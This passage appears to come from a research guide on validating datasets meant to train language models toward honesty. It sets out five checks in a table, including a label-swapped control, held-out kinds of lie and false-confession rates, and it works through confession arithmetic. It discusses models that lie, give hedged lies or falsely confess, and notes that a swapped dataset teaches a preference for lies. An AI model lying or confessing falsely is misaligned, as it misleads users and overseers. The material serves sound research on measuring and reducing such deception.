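A dataset built according to every recommendation can still teach the wrong lesson, so its designers need to train a model on it and compare the result with a baseline. Researchers have tried each of the five checks below in work on honesty, but nobody has applied all five to one dataset.

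| Check | What to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| True-label control | Training on the correct labels and on the same text with the labels swapped | Both models become equally honest |
| Ordinary-data control | Training on the honesty data and on the same amount of ordinary chat | The chat produces most of the gain |
| Held-out kinds of lie | Kinds of lie in the training data and kinds left out entirely | Only the familiar kinds become rarer |
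| False confessions | Confessions after lies and after honest answers | The model also confesses when it has done nothing wrong |
| Factual accuracy | Answers to simple questions before and after training | The model gets more of them wrong |

The first check isolates the effect of the labels, so the blog experiment needed both a true set and a false one. The swapped version teaches a model to prefer lies, so researchers should use it only in experiments.

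Ordinary chat data is a useful control only if its replies also come from a matching source. Casademunt and colleagues used Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and replies, but first had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite the replies. They were studying Chinese censorship, and training on a Western model's replies might have weakened that censorship for reasons unrelated to honesty.

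Before training, the designers should choose which kinds of lie to leave out for the held-out check, and they should avoid looking at its results while they adjust the settings. A random tenth of the examples would not work for this check because it contains the same cues as the rest.

False confessions deserve attention even at a low rate, because they can outnumber true ones when a model rarely lies. Suppose a model lies in 10 of 1,000 replies and confesses to 9 of those lies. If it also confesses after 11% of its honest replies, the rate Li and colleagues saw on two of their tasks, it would make about 109 false confessions, and only about 8% of its confessions would be true.

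The accuracy check should use questions that the model answered correctly before training, with the untrained model's score on a second attempt as the baseline.

Before any of this, someone should read the data. Reading a few examples would have exposed the mistake in an honesty file from Anthropic researchers that contained only dishonest responses. Partial mistakes are harder to find. Li and colleagues found that transfer got worse when 10% of the confessions were reversed. At that rate, a random sample of 20 examples has an 88% chance of including at least one bad label. But the reader also needs to see the model's neutral answers alongside the examples, because without them a hedged lie looks sincere.
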